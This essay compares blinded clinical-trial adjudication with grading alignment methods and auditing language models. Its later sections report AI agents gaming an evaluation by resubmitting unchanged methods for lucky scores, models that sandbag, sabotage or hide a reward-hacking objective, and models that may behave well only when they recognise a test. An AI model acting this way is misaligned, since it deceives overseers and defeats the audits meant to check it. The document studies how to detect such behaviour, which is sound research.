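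An Estonian trial of hormone therapy after the menopause came closer to a fair comparison by testing the same treatment both blind and open. In *Results from a blind and a non-blind randomised trial run in parallel* (Veerus, Fischer and colleagues, 2012), researchers randomly assigned 4170 women to four groups before asking for their final consent. Two groups formed a blind trial of hormones against placebo, and two formed an open trial of hormones against no treatment. Each woman learned which trial she was in and could then decline. The blind trial enrolled 777 women and the open trial 1001.

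Women in the blind trial had fewer recorded illnesses than women in the open trial. The hazard ratio, blind to open, was 0.77 for coronary heart disease (0.64 to 0.93) and 0.82 for all the outcomes combined (0.72 to 0.94). These ratios compare how often women fell ill or received a diagnosis, not how the hormones appeared to affect them. To see whether that apparent effect differed between the trials, one has to compare the hormone groups with each other and the control groups with each other. If blinding lowers the number of diagnoses by the same proportion in the hormone and control groups, the apparent effect stays the same.

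| Outcome, 2001 to 2007 | Hormone groups, blind to open | Control groups, blind to open | Effect of hormones in the open trial divided by effect in the blind trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | 0.77 | 0.78 | 1.01 (0.70 to 1.46) |
| Cerebrovascular disease | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.64 (0.32 to 1.26) |
| Bone fractures | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.94 (0.60 to 1.47) |
| All outcomes combined | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.98 (0.74 to 1.28) |

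The last column is the third column divided by the second, with intervals calculated from the published ones. A value below 1 means the open trial made hormones look better. For all outcomes together, the two designs gave nearly the same effect, and Veerus and colleagues conclude that the open trial did not exaggerate it. The interval is still compatible with a bias of about a quarter in either direction. Cerebrovascular disease, which includes strokes, is a possible exception, but there were too few cases to tell.

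The lower rates in the blind trial probably have several causes. One seems to be who joined, since women who accepted a possible placebo had fewer strokes and related illnesses than those who refused. Knowing the treatment also affected behaviour. In the open trial, women taking hormones made many more health care visits than untreated women, while in the blind trial the two groups made similar numbers. The extra visits may have led to more diagnoses.

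The trial took its outcomes from insurance, cancer and death registries. The staff who matched the records did not know the assignments, but the doctors who made the diagnoses in the open trial could often know them. No committee reviewed the cases, so the open trial lacked the blinded review that is the main safeguard of a PROBE trial. The result is mildly encouraging for open trials in general, but it does not separate the effects of observer bias, biased case finding and performance bias.

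### What a committee costs

Godolphin, Bath and colleagues (2020), in *Cost-benefit of outcome adjudication in nine randomised stroke trials*, estimated the cost of adjudicating the main outcome in trials with 25,436 participants. The figures are rough because they come from questionnaires that trial teams filled in afterwards. The cost per trial ranged from £2,733 to £135,627, with two trials above £100,000. On average, each verdict that the committee changed cost about £2,295.

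At that price, £100,000 buys about 44 changed verdicts. If the site investigators were blind to treatment, those changes will mostly fall evenly on the two arms and leave the effect unchanged, as they did in POINT. If the investigators knew the treatment, the same 44 changes could remove a false benefit. The average cost of a changed verdict is therefore a poor guide to whether a committee is worthwhile, because it doesn't show how unevenly the changes fall between the arms.

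A trial that follows up all its patients by telephone can save money by skipping the site assessment and having one blinded central team do the scoring, as Godolphin and colleagues suggest. This suits a disability score better than a suspected heart attack, which the local hospital has to diagnose and treat in any case.

### When to pay for one

The first question is whether the site investigators will really be blind. If a drug has an obvious side effect, they can often tell who is taking it, and a nominally double-blind trial where this happens should be treated as open-label. The second question is how much judgement the outcome requires, and whether the committee would have any evidence on which to base that judgement.

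| Site investigators | Outcome | Is a committee worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | Needs little judgement | No |
| Blind | Needs a lot of judgement | Only if its members would make clearly fewer errors than the sites |
| Know the treatment | Death from any cause | No, so spend the money on finding out who has died |
| Know the treatment | An event that strangers can judge from records, such as a stroke | Yes, with triggers or a fixed schedule of checks to find the cases |
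| Know the treatment | The patient's own report or a doctor's decision to treat | No, so change the outcome or blind part of the decision |

For blinded sites, the table follows Kahan, Feagan and Jairath (2017), who recommend in *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials* choosing whichever assessors make fewer errors, and using central assessors only if the gain in accuracy justifies the cost. They add that trialists often don't know the error rates. A site doctor who examined the patient may judge the outcome more accurately than an expert with an incomplete file, as PARAGON-HF suggests.

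Godolphin and colleagues go further than the table for sites that know the treatment. They consider adjudication more important in open trials even for key secondary and safety outcomes that are objective. That seems hard to justify for deaths from any cause, where a committee could correct little more than a date. It makes sense for an objective outcome with a complicated definition, such as a heart attack whose diagnosis depends on several blood tests.

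A trial can tolerate more bias when the expected effect is large. If unblinded investigators multiply the odds ratio by 0.87, as they may have done in REVASCAT, a true odds ratio of 0.57 becomes 0.50, and the conclusion that the treatment works is still correct. In a trial designed to detect an odds ratio of 0.87, the same bias would make an ineffective treatment appear to have the full expected benefit. Such a trial also has to be large, which makes a false benefit more likely to be statistically significant. A committee is therefore most useful in large open trials of treatments with modest effects, although it also costs the most in those trials.

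By these criteria CREST-2 needed both its stroke committee and the scheduled questionnaire that helped to find the cases.

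## Grading an alignment method without telling graders which outputs it produced

When a team trains a language model to deceive people less often, it has to know what it did to the model, as a surgeon has to know who had the operation, but the people scoring the results don't. These graders serve as the adjudication committee, with conversation transcripts in place of dossiers, and score each transcript against a written rubric. One arm contains transcripts from the model trained with the new method, and the other contains transcripts from the baseline, which is the same model without that training.

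Some parts of a blinded comparison are easier with an alignment method than with surgery. A script can send the same questions to both models, which removes most performance bias, and a team can give the same transcripts to as many graders as it likes. Masking the graders can be harder because the method changes the text they read, whereas an operation on the neck leaves a brain scan looking much the same.

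### From the rubric to the unmasking

The team writes the rubric, including its definition of deception, before anyone reads a transcript. Researchers disagree about that definition. Annotators for *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) counted a response as deceptive if it left the reader with a misleading impression, and were instructed not to infer intent. The annotation guide in *Mitigating Deceptive Alignment via Self-Monitoring* (2025) makes intent the core of deception and excludes errors caused by ignorance. If a method makes a model better informed but no more honest, graders could count fewer deceptive transcripts using the first definition but the same number using the second.

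The wording of the judge's instructions also affects the verdicts. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), one language model judged responses under twelve versions of its instructions, and the share it called harmful shifted by up to 24.2 percentage points. A builder who chose the wording after seeing the verdicts could improve the result considerably.

Next, a script draws the transcripts. It uses the same prompts and settings for both models, takes the same number from each at random, and discards failed runs by a rule fixed in advance. If the builder picks the transcripts instead, those choices affect the results even when graders are blind, just as site investigators' choices affect a committee's results. Using triggers to select transcripts is also risky. For example, a search for phrases like "I must hide this" in a model's written reasoning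 would find fewer cases if the method had only changed how the model words its reasoning.

A third person, who neither built the method nor grades it, gives each transcript a random code and keeps the list linking codes to arms. This person also removes model names, dates and any fixed marker the method adds, such as a special tag before an answer. System prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, need more selective editing. If the method works by adding the sentence "never mislead the user", the third person must remove that sentence. But if the test scenario instructs the model to hide a product's faults, graders need to see that instruction to recognize the deception.

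*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compared a targeted ablation, which disables a chosen part of a model, with a random one. Two people labelled the pooled cases from both arms, and the outside annotator's form contained neither the name of the arm nor the result of an automatic screening. The paper calls this blinding "a property of the file and not of an instruction". That is a good rule because an instruction to ignore a visible label works only if graders can follow it. Graders should not see earlier verdicts either. In *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026), human annotators saw neither the model's identity nor the labels a model judge had already assigned.

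The code holder then mixes the arms in random order, so that a grader who becomes stricter over the week affects both arms equally. When the grader is a language model, its instructions must be identical for every transcript. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports that adding irrelevant version numbers and committee notes to a judge's policy flipped 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. If such a note appeared in only one arm's files, that arm would look worse even if its outputs were equally safe.

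Two graders read each transcript independently, and a third settles disagreements. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), a test of deception in software work, used this arrangement for its human labels. It then tested three model judges, which received the request, the output and the criteria but not the name of the model that wrote the output. The best judge matched the final human labels 94.0% of the time. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, the two annotators agreed on 84% of cases before they reconciled their labels. At that rate, 400 transcripts would take 864 readings, 800 by the first two graders and 64 by the third.

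A second grader also shows how much the result depends on who grades. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) reports a test of a prompting method for medical models. Two language models judged the same 3534 responses and agreed on only 67% of them (kappa 0.19). In 1147 of the 1162 disagreements, the first judge called the response unsafe and the second called it safe. On a common set of 1200 pairs, the method reduced unsafe responses by 24.7 percentage points according to the first judge and 13.1 according to the second. A tie-breaker can't resolve a disagreement like this, because the final count would mostly depend on which judge's threshold the tie-breaker shared. The team would have to clarify the rubric, try it on transcripts from outside the experiment, and start again.

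After giving a verdict, each grader guesses which arm produced the output and points to what suggested it, as members of an adjudication committee can. The person holding the list that matches outputs to arms releases it only after the verdicts are final and the team has fixed its analysis code.

### An example with 400 transcripts

In a hypothetical example, a team samples 200 transcripts from each arm. Blinded graders judge 40 deceptive under the method and 60 under the baseline. Another grader, who believes in the method, knows which arm each transcript came from. She agrees with the blinded graders about every baseline transcript but excuses eight of the 40 they judged deceptive under the method, perhaps because she thinks the model "probably misunderstood the question".

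| Who graded | Method: deceptive / not | Baseline: deceptive / not | Odds ratio, method to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded graders | 40 / 160 | 60 / 140 | 0.25 ÷ 0.43 = 0.58 |
| Grader who knows the arm | 32 / 168 | 60 / 140 | 0.19 ÷ 0.43 = 0.44 |

Dividing the second odds ratio by the first gives an ROR of 0.76. The drop in the deception rate grew from 10 percentage points to 14, although she and the blinded graders agreed on 98% of the transcripts.

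As with patients, adding more transcripts does not reduce this bias, and large samples of transcripts are much easier to collect. With 2000 per arm, a grader who excused the same 4% of the method's transcripts would make a useless method appear to have a statistically significant benefit.

### When the method shows in the text

A model's habits remain in a transcript after names are removed. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten language models each choose 20 ready-made sentences for a story from a list of 200. A simple classifier could identify the model from these choices alone 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Training for honesty may leave a clearer trace, such as shorter answers or a fixed way of admitting doubt.

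Suppose the method teaches a model to say "I can't state that honestly" whenever someone asks it to mislead a customer. Graders will soon connect the phrase with one arm. If the code holder deletes the phrase, graders can no longer tell that the model refused, which may be what they are supposed to score. Replacing the whole answer with "[the model declined]" keeps the refusal but hides anything that came after it. The jailbreak rubric in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives a clean refusal 1 out of 10, and gives 2 to 4 to a response that mostly refuses but leaks some hedged help. Graders could not make that distinction from the edited text. Paraphrasing both arms with another model may also remove something graders need, such as a "probably" that made a statement honest. Trialists face the same problem when the outcome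 is whether an implant has come loose, because hiding the implant would also hide the loosening.

Giving the baseline the same marker may be better. The builder could train the baseline on the same number of examples, in the same tone and format, but with nothing in them about honesty. This would work like a sham operation. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* used a control of this kind, a random ablation. Such a control is less useful when the marker is itself the desired behaviour, because a baseline trained to refuse in the same way has received part of the method.

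The team can also choose an outcome that requires less judgment. MASK, one of the deception benchmarks Chen and colleagues used, counts a model as lying when it contradicts, under pressure, a belief it states when asked neutrally. A grader who recognizes which arm an output came from would find it harder to excuse such a contradiction than a vaguely misleading impression.

Style can also cause grading errors when the grader never works out which arm is which. In the medical test, the two judges' rates of unsafe verdicts differed by 54 percentage points for responses from Gemini 3.5 Flash and by less than 5 for those from Grok 4.3, so the judges' strictness seems to have depended on how each model writes. If a method changes a model's style, a blinded judge may make more errors in one arm than in the other. Blinding doesn't prevent this differential misclassification because it occurs without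 observer bias. The team has to compare the judge with careful human graders separately in each arm.

### The same text under different labels

Several recent experiments have changed what graders believed about a text without changing the text. Haverals and Martin (2025) ran the largest of these to include people, reported in *The human-authorship halo*. They took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial story in many styles, and had GPT-4 write a version of each. Then 556 people and 13 language models chose which passage in each pair better matched the intended style. Some saw no labels, some saw the passages correctly labeled "human" or "AI", and some saw those labels swapped.

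| Labels | People who chose the AI version | Models' choices of the AI version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

The difference between swapped and true labels was 13.7 percentage points for people (odds ratio 1.75) and 34.3 points for models (odds ratio 4.21). The models' bias was about the same size with the plainer labels "AI-authored" and "human-authored", so Queneau's fame does not explain it. Model graders therefore need blinding too, possibly more than human graders do.

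Graders of an alignment method usually compare two models rather than a model and a person. Chae and colleagues tested something closer to this with the sets of story ingredients. They paired selections that a judge had scored almost equally when blind, then showed them again labeled "your own selection" or "another language model", whether or not the label was true. On a scale of 1 to 7, the average score was about 4.9 with the first label and 4.5 with the second. The true source of the selection made almost no difference.

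The direction of the effect varies between studies. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate their agreement with 4800 statements on political and social topics, each under ten conditions, for 192,000 ratings. Three of the four agreed less with a statement when told that they had written it than when they saw no source. Nationality had a larger effect. Attributing a statement to "a person from China" lowered the ratings of DeepSeek's model by about 6 points on average and by 24 on international relations. Rating agreement with a political claim is a different task from scoring quality, which may explain why the two studies' results for self-labels differ. Because a label's effect on a new grading task is hard to predict, removing the label is safer than correcting for it.

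In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) studied safety verdicts, the kind closest to an alignment team's. Three models judged the same 1520 responses with and without an added sentence about what the scores would mean for the model under evaluation, such as retraining, shutdown or release to millions of users. The largest change was in DeepSeek-R1's verdicts on ambiguous responses. It called 33.1% of them unsafe without the added sentence and 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to release. This drop probably overstates the effect, since it is the largest of 72 comparisons and DeepSeek-R1's answers vary somewhat between runs. Unsafe verdicts became less common or stayed level in 58 of the 72 comparisons, but counting ties as leniency makes the pattern look stronger than it is.

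In that experiment, the sentence applied to every response. A grader who knows the arms and has heard that the company hopes to release the new model will be lenient toward one arm only, which biases the comparison. Asking the grader afterwards about this influence does not protect against it. A keyword search of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning in 4560 judgments found no mention of the consequences. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) likewise reports that cues about a text's source often changed models' verdicts without the models acknowledging it, especially on creative tasks.

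### No paired test in alignment yet

None of these experiments told graders which arm of an alignment experiment a transcript came from. No alignment study appears to have had both blind and non-blind graders score the same outputs, as the 21 clinical trials in the 2012 review of observer bias did. Those trials are still the best guide to the likely size of the bias in human graders who work alongside the builder, though they involved wounds and symptoms rather than text.

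The closest example is a check in *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), which examines how instructions to pursue profit affect models' behaviour. The researchers scored all 3600 trials twice, the second time with the model's written reasoning hidden. About 6% of the labels changed, but the estimated effect only moved from 6.8 to 6.7 percentage points, so the changes must have nearly cancelled out. This suggests that the reasoning did not sway the scores much. It doesn't show what would have happened if the judges had known which trials contained the profit instruction.

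A paired test would be easy to run with a model grader, which keeps no memory of a transcript between separate runs. It could score the 400 transcripts in the constructed example once with the arm hidden and once with it shown, but the test would need more transcripts than that. Suppose 5% of the grader's verdicts change between identical runs, equally often in each direction. Eight excused transcripts would then be only about 1.5 standard errors from the result expected without bias. With 800 transcripts per arm, the same rate of excuses would be about 3 standard errors from that result. Human graders would remember what they had read, so the team would have to assign them at random to see the arm or not.

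### Judges that favour their own outputs

A language model may score its own outputs too generously even when it isn't told which ones are its own. The size of this self-preference is disputed, partly because a model's high scores for its own outputs may be accurate. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores for its own responses with "gold" judgments, which serve as a proxy for the responses' real quality. *UDA* (2025) compares judges with one another and found that the bias on one set of questions ranged from −38% to +90%, so some models underrated themselves.

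Chae and colleagues also tested for self-preference, meaning whether judges scored their own selections higher, when the judges saw no labels. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than the others', and one of the Qwen models scored its own 0.90 points lower. But other judges also gave Kimi's selections high scores. After they adjusted for the quality of the selections and how harshly each judge scored, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score, the average self-preference was 0.003 points (−0.05 to 0.06).

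Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that language models acting as judges still favored their own outputs under strict yes-or-no rubrics, including ones that a program could check. When an output failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it by mistake if it was their own. On HealthBench, a medical test with more subjective criteria, this bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. Using several judges reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

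Both results can be right, because the judges in the first study saw lists of sentences that no model had written, while those in the second graded models' actual answers and code. A model that misreads an instruction when it writes may well misread it again when it grades. If so, part of the bias comes from this repeated misreading, and hiding the author's name would not remove that part.

Self-preference matters less when both arms come from the same model, because a judge that favours that model will favour both. It matters a great deal if training under the method used text written by the judge, because the method's outputs would then resemble the judge's own more than the baseline's would. The simplest precaution is to choose judges from developers whose models had no part in either arm.

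### What the graders knew in the August 2026 study

Chen and colleagues replaced the human method builder with software. Their paper first appeared in August 2026 as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and a later version has the more cautious title given above. Teams of Claude Opus 4.8 agents proposed ways to train ten failings, including deception and sycophancy, out of small open models, and tried roughly 150 methods for each failing.

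A separate evaluator program, not the agents, loaded each trained model, ran the benchmarks and returned only the scores. A fixed rule or a language model scored the responses, depending on the benchmark. The best methods then went through Petri, an automated audit in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 both held the conversations and scored the worst behaviour in each from 1 to 10.

The paper's sections on evaluation and on the audits do not state whether the judges could tell which transcripts came from a trained model. An automated pipeline can run without giving judges that information, so they may well have been blinded, but readers have to guess, as they do with many open-label trials. Those sections also don't mention mixing transcripts from different arms or asking the judge to guess which arm each came from. A sentence on what the judge received, like the one in *SWE-DeceptionBench*, would have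 made clear whether the judges were blinded.

Self-preference is unlikely to explain the main results, because both arms came from the same small model and the rules forbade training it on Claude's outputs. The study's novelty comparison is more vulnerable to this bias, because three Claude models scored ideas from both human researchers and the Claude agents. The human ideas scored 36 and the agents' winning method on sycophancy scored 39. A slight preference for Claude's way of writing could account for a gap that small.

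### What blind grading cannot correct

Even when blind graders score every transcript correctly, the results can be misleading, because the builder can tune the method to the test. Chen and colleagues showed this by having one team of agents develop methods using a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document hijack a model. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score on that benchmark. On two benchmarks the team had never seen, it closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap, where the negative figure means the model got worse.

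A milder version of this may have occurred in the main experiment on deception. The best method closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks the agents were optimizing for. In the Petri audit, it lowered the score from the untrained model's 7.5 to 5.7, little more than a quarter of the way to the safest score of 1. The two scales are not equivalent, but a method from the middle of the rankings did just as well in the audit (5.4), so moving from the middle to the top seems to have improved only the benchmark scores.

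Builders can also choose which runs to submit. If none of 150 methods has any effect and each score has a standard error of 3 points, the best score will still be about 8 points above the baseline on average, however well the graders are blinded. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this biases their best scores upwards. They also searched their agents' records for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of 1601 cases. In 26 of those, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, and one such rerun reached the top three of its rankings.

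The remedy for both problems is a test the builder has not used to make any choice. Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark hidden from the agents but used it to pick which of the leading methods to report, so they treated Petri as the real test in their main experiments. Their agents also had to describe each method in writing before seeing its score, which works like registering a clinical trial.

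Blinded graders assess only what the rubric asks about. If it asks only about deception, they will correctly grade a model that refuses every request as not deceptive, so refusals must be measured separately. In a week-long run on a larger model, with the Petri audit as the target, Chen and colleagues rejected the submission with the highest combined safety score, 48.0, because it refused too many harmless requests. The best submission that passed all their checks scored 21.6.

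Finally, the model may recognize that it is being tested and behave well only for that reason. In the same run, Chen and colleagues had a judge rate each conversation from 1 (no sign of such awareness) to 10 (the model announced the test unprompted and explained how it knew). They rejected any method that raised the average above the untrained model's. This check only catches a model that says what it has noticed, because the transcript of one that notices and says nothing looks the same as an honest one.

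## Auditors who are not told what was done to a model

A grader scores the transcripts it is given, but an auditor also decides what to ask the model. Knowing the training method can therefore bias an auditor's search as well as the verdict, just as site investigators who know the treatment can bias which cases reach the adjudication committee. Suppose two models each lie in 1% of conversations, and an auditor who suspects that a new training method causes lying holds 300 conversations with the model trained that way and 100 with the baseline. The auditor has a 95% chance of seeing at least one lie from the first model and a 63% chance from the second, even if they judge every conversation correctly.

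Researchers may hide three things about a model from its auditors, each for a different purpose. If auditors don't know whether the model has a fault, researchers can count how often they report a fault in a sound model. If they don't know what the fault is, the audit tests whether they could find a problem that nobody had predicted. If they don't know how the model was trained, they can compare the training method with a baseline without favouring either.

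### Finding a fault that the auditor knows is there

Researchers test auditors with auditing games, in which one team plants a fault in a model and another team looks for it. Several recent games build on one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025). In that game, the researchers gave a model the objective of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a score is calculated, and trained it to conceal that objective. Three of the four blinded human teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

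Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate from 19% to 99%. The same teams can't play again to narrow the range because, as Sheshadri and colleagues put it, games with human auditors "cannot be repeated after unblinding". Software can start each attempt with no memory of the last. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that played the Marks game many times. A single agent won 13% of the time and tended to fixate on early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. The developers had used this game to improve the agents, so the agents might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

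AuditBench has many more models, 56 in total, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, invented citations or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Each behaviour appears in four models, because the researchers used two ways of planting it and two ways of training the model not to confess. The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, which was told that every model had a planted behaviour but not which one. After each investigation it made ten predictions, and another language model decided whether any of them was right. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools.

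| What the agent could use besides ordinary conversation | Investigations that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Results of an automated Petri audit | 30.9% |
| A tool that alters the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| A helper model that supplies the first words of many answers | 51.6% |
| A helper model that gets the target to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
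| A helper model that gets the target to continue pieces of plain text | 58.0% |

Some tools made the agent worse at auditing by sending it after false leads. Models altered to be more honest often admitted to faults they didn't have. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as agents without them, and in half of their investigations they used the questions to test ideas from Petri. Like members of an adjudication committee, auditors should probably form their own view before they read anyone else's report.

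How the researchers planted the behaviour affected success about as much as the tools did. Average success across the tools was 51.3% on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confessing. It was 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training. On that group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group is more like a model whose fault arose by accident, so the 58% is a poor forecast of how a real audit would go.

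### Training data can help the auditor and reveal the method

When Anthropic's agents played the Marks game, the most useful tools were a program that searches the training data by meaning and interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity. An auditor who finds thousands of training documents about one odd behaviour only has to check whether the model shows that behaviour.

The same documents can reveal which model received a new training method. This does no harm if the aim is to find any fault before release, but if the aim is to learn whether the new method produces fewer faults than the old one, it unblinds the auditor just as an operation note unblinds a committee. A compromise would be to pool the training data from every model in the comparison and remove the labels showing which model each document came from. Auditors would learn which faults were possible but would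 still have to work out which models had them. However, they could no longer show that they can find a fault without a hint, and a model's behaviour might still reveal which documents it was trained on.

Withholding the training data from auditors does not always hide it either. One AuditBench behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and to treat everyone else normally. The agent rarely noticed this in ordinary conversation. But when a helper model got the target to write the user's side of a conversation, the target invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which was a trace of its training data. The agent then tested how the target treated such users, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 investigations of one version and 14 of 16 of another. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that planted behaviours may be easier to find than faults that emerge more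 diffusely, and traces like this are one reason to think so.

Even with complete records, an auditor can miss some kinds of manipulation. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) distinguishes between a developer who changes a model's parameters by hand and one who trains many models and presents the most convenient. An auditor with the training data and code can detect the first, but rerunning the code would not show that the second had picked one model from many. The paper suggests that developers register in advance how they will choose a model, so that auditors can check the chosen model against that plan. Blind grading likewise doesn't reveal when a builder has submitted the best of 150 methods.

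### Why some of the models must be clean

The AuditBench agent had to make ten predictions about every model, and every model had a planted behaviour. It would have made ten predictions about a clean model too, but the benchmark included no clean models, so it could not measure false alarms on them.

Suppose a game has 10 altered models and 10 clean ones, and the auditor flags 9 of the altered models and 4 of the clean ones. The hit rate is 90% and the false alarm rate is 40%. At these rates, the probability that a flagged model was altered depends on how common altered models are.

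| Share of models that are altered | Altered models flagged, per 1000 audited | Clean models flagged, per 1000 audited | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in two | 450 | 200 | 69% |
| One in ten | 90 | 360 | 20% |
| One in a hundred | 9 | 396 | 2% |

The general rule is:

odds that a flag is right = odds that a model is altered × (hit rate ÷ false alarm rate)

When one model in ten is altered, the odds that a given model is altered are 1 to 9. Multiplying by 90/40, the ratio of the hit rate to the false alarm rate, gives odds of 1 to 4 for a flagged model, so one flag in five is correct. For half the flags to be correct, the hit rate would have to be nine times the false alarm rate, for example 90% and 10%. If the game had contained only altered models and the auditor had known it, the researchers would have reported the 90% hit rate but could not have measured the 40%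 false alarm rate.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, added clean models to their game for this reason. Two of the five models in the final game sandbagged, meaning that they hid their abilities by doing badly on tests, and three were clean. Two of the clean models had harmless oddities, such as overusing double negatives, which served as a sham operation so that auditors could not win just by noticing that someone had retrained a model. A referee enforced the rules, and auditors had to report anything they learned by accident about how the models had been trained.

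After 160 person-hours, the auditors had flagged all three clean models and only one of the two sandbaggers. They wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", the sandbagger they had missed. One clean model was a copy of a small model with extra layers that did nothing, so it looked like a large model but performed like a small one. The auditors were 95% sure that it was sandbagging.

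In a second phase of 80 person-hours, the auditors were allowed to train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer to a test question restored its hidden ability, so the auditors caught Cedar. But they lowered their suspicion of the sandbagger they had flagged earlier to 49%, and they still flagged two of the clean models. Training also improved some clean models, so improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

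Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, got a much better result on an easier task. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic but not to conceal it, and added two clean ones. An automated agent produced about 2100 transcripts, and a human auditor then identified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because the evidence against the other two was hard to see among thousands of transcripts. The auditor found that evidence by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

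| Audit | Altered models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Taylor and colleagues, second phase | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Treutlein and colleagues | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |

These games are too small to measure a false alarm rate. An auditor who wrongly flags half of all clean models would still clear both clean models in the last row a quarter of the time. An auditor would have to clear 29 clean models without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10%.

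The largest recent auditing game with clean controls used records of AI safety research instead of models. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang et al., 2026), 25 people carried out 104 audits of 22 records, 12 of which a researcher had sabotaged. The auditors knew that the chance of sabotage was 50%. When a flag required them to be at least 54% sure of sabotage, they flagged sabotaged records 51% of the time and honest ones 31%. Lowering the threshold to 30% raised these rates to 82% and 73%. At a 50% threshold, if only 1% of records were sabotaged, about 1.6% of flags would be correct.

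The auditors also fully identified 17% of the specific flaws they could have found. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5.1, identified 32%, although unlike the human auditors it could not run experiments. The study had only ten research questions, so the difference may be due to chance.

### Independence and blindness

The human auditor in the game by Treutlein and colleagues was Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher who does a similar job in the company's real audits. He was blinded to which models were saboteurs but was not independent of the company.

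Evaluators who work inside a laboratory can be independent of it and still know almost everything about how it trains its models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to such evaluators in September 2026, and OpenAI promised to follow. In October, six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, moved into Anthropic's offices. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that they have roughly the same access to internal tools as the company's own risk staff. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, although Anthropic can insist on removing a few kinds of information that the two agreed on in advance.

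Other evaluators have less independence. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest need the company's permission to publish. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund the work of Accenture, which it named as its first embedded evaluator, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) also points to conflicts of interest and to companies' power over their evaluators. Hiding which model is which would not remove an evaluator's financial interest in keeping the client happy. Financially independent evaluators can still have observer bias, since someone who has watched a method develop for months may come to hope that it works.

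Inside knowledge helps an auditor judge a company's reasoning. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report from February 2026 and decided that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One objection was that a survey of how people used the model had too small a sample and badly framed questions. A reviewer who saw only the model's answers could not have discovered these problems.

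Knowing what was done to a model also helps when a fault appears only in rare situations and missing it would have serious consequences, because the auditor may know where to look. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which can make their work less rigorous. A company could make this worse by describing ordinary secrecy as blinding. In a properly blinded audit, someone other than the company holds the hidden information and gives it to the auditor on a fixed date.

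Blindness matters more when the audit compares two methods or measures how often auditors are wrong. It also matters when a favourable verdict would let a company release a product, for the same reason as in grading.

### A blind first pass, then an informed one

An audit could get some of the benefits of both by doing the blind work first. None of the audits described here used the full procedure proposed below.

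1. A third person gives random codes to several models, including some trained with the new method, some baselines and some clean models with harmless oddities. The auditor gets the same number of hours for each.
2. The auditor records how likely each model is to have a fault, what the fault might be and what evidence supports it. The third person locks this report.
3. The third person releases the codes, training data, code and description of the method. The auditor searches again and explains every change to the first report.
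4. The auditor runs every test invented in the second pass on all the models, and blinded graders score the results.

The comparison between methods would rest on the first report, and the developers would use both reports to fix faults. The fourth step is needed because an informed auditor will design tests around the new method's weaknesses. If the auditor runs those tests only on the new model, that model will seem to have more faults than the baseline, as in the example of 300 and 100 conversations. Running them on every model removes the difference in effort, though the tests may still be better at finding one method's weaknesses than the other's.

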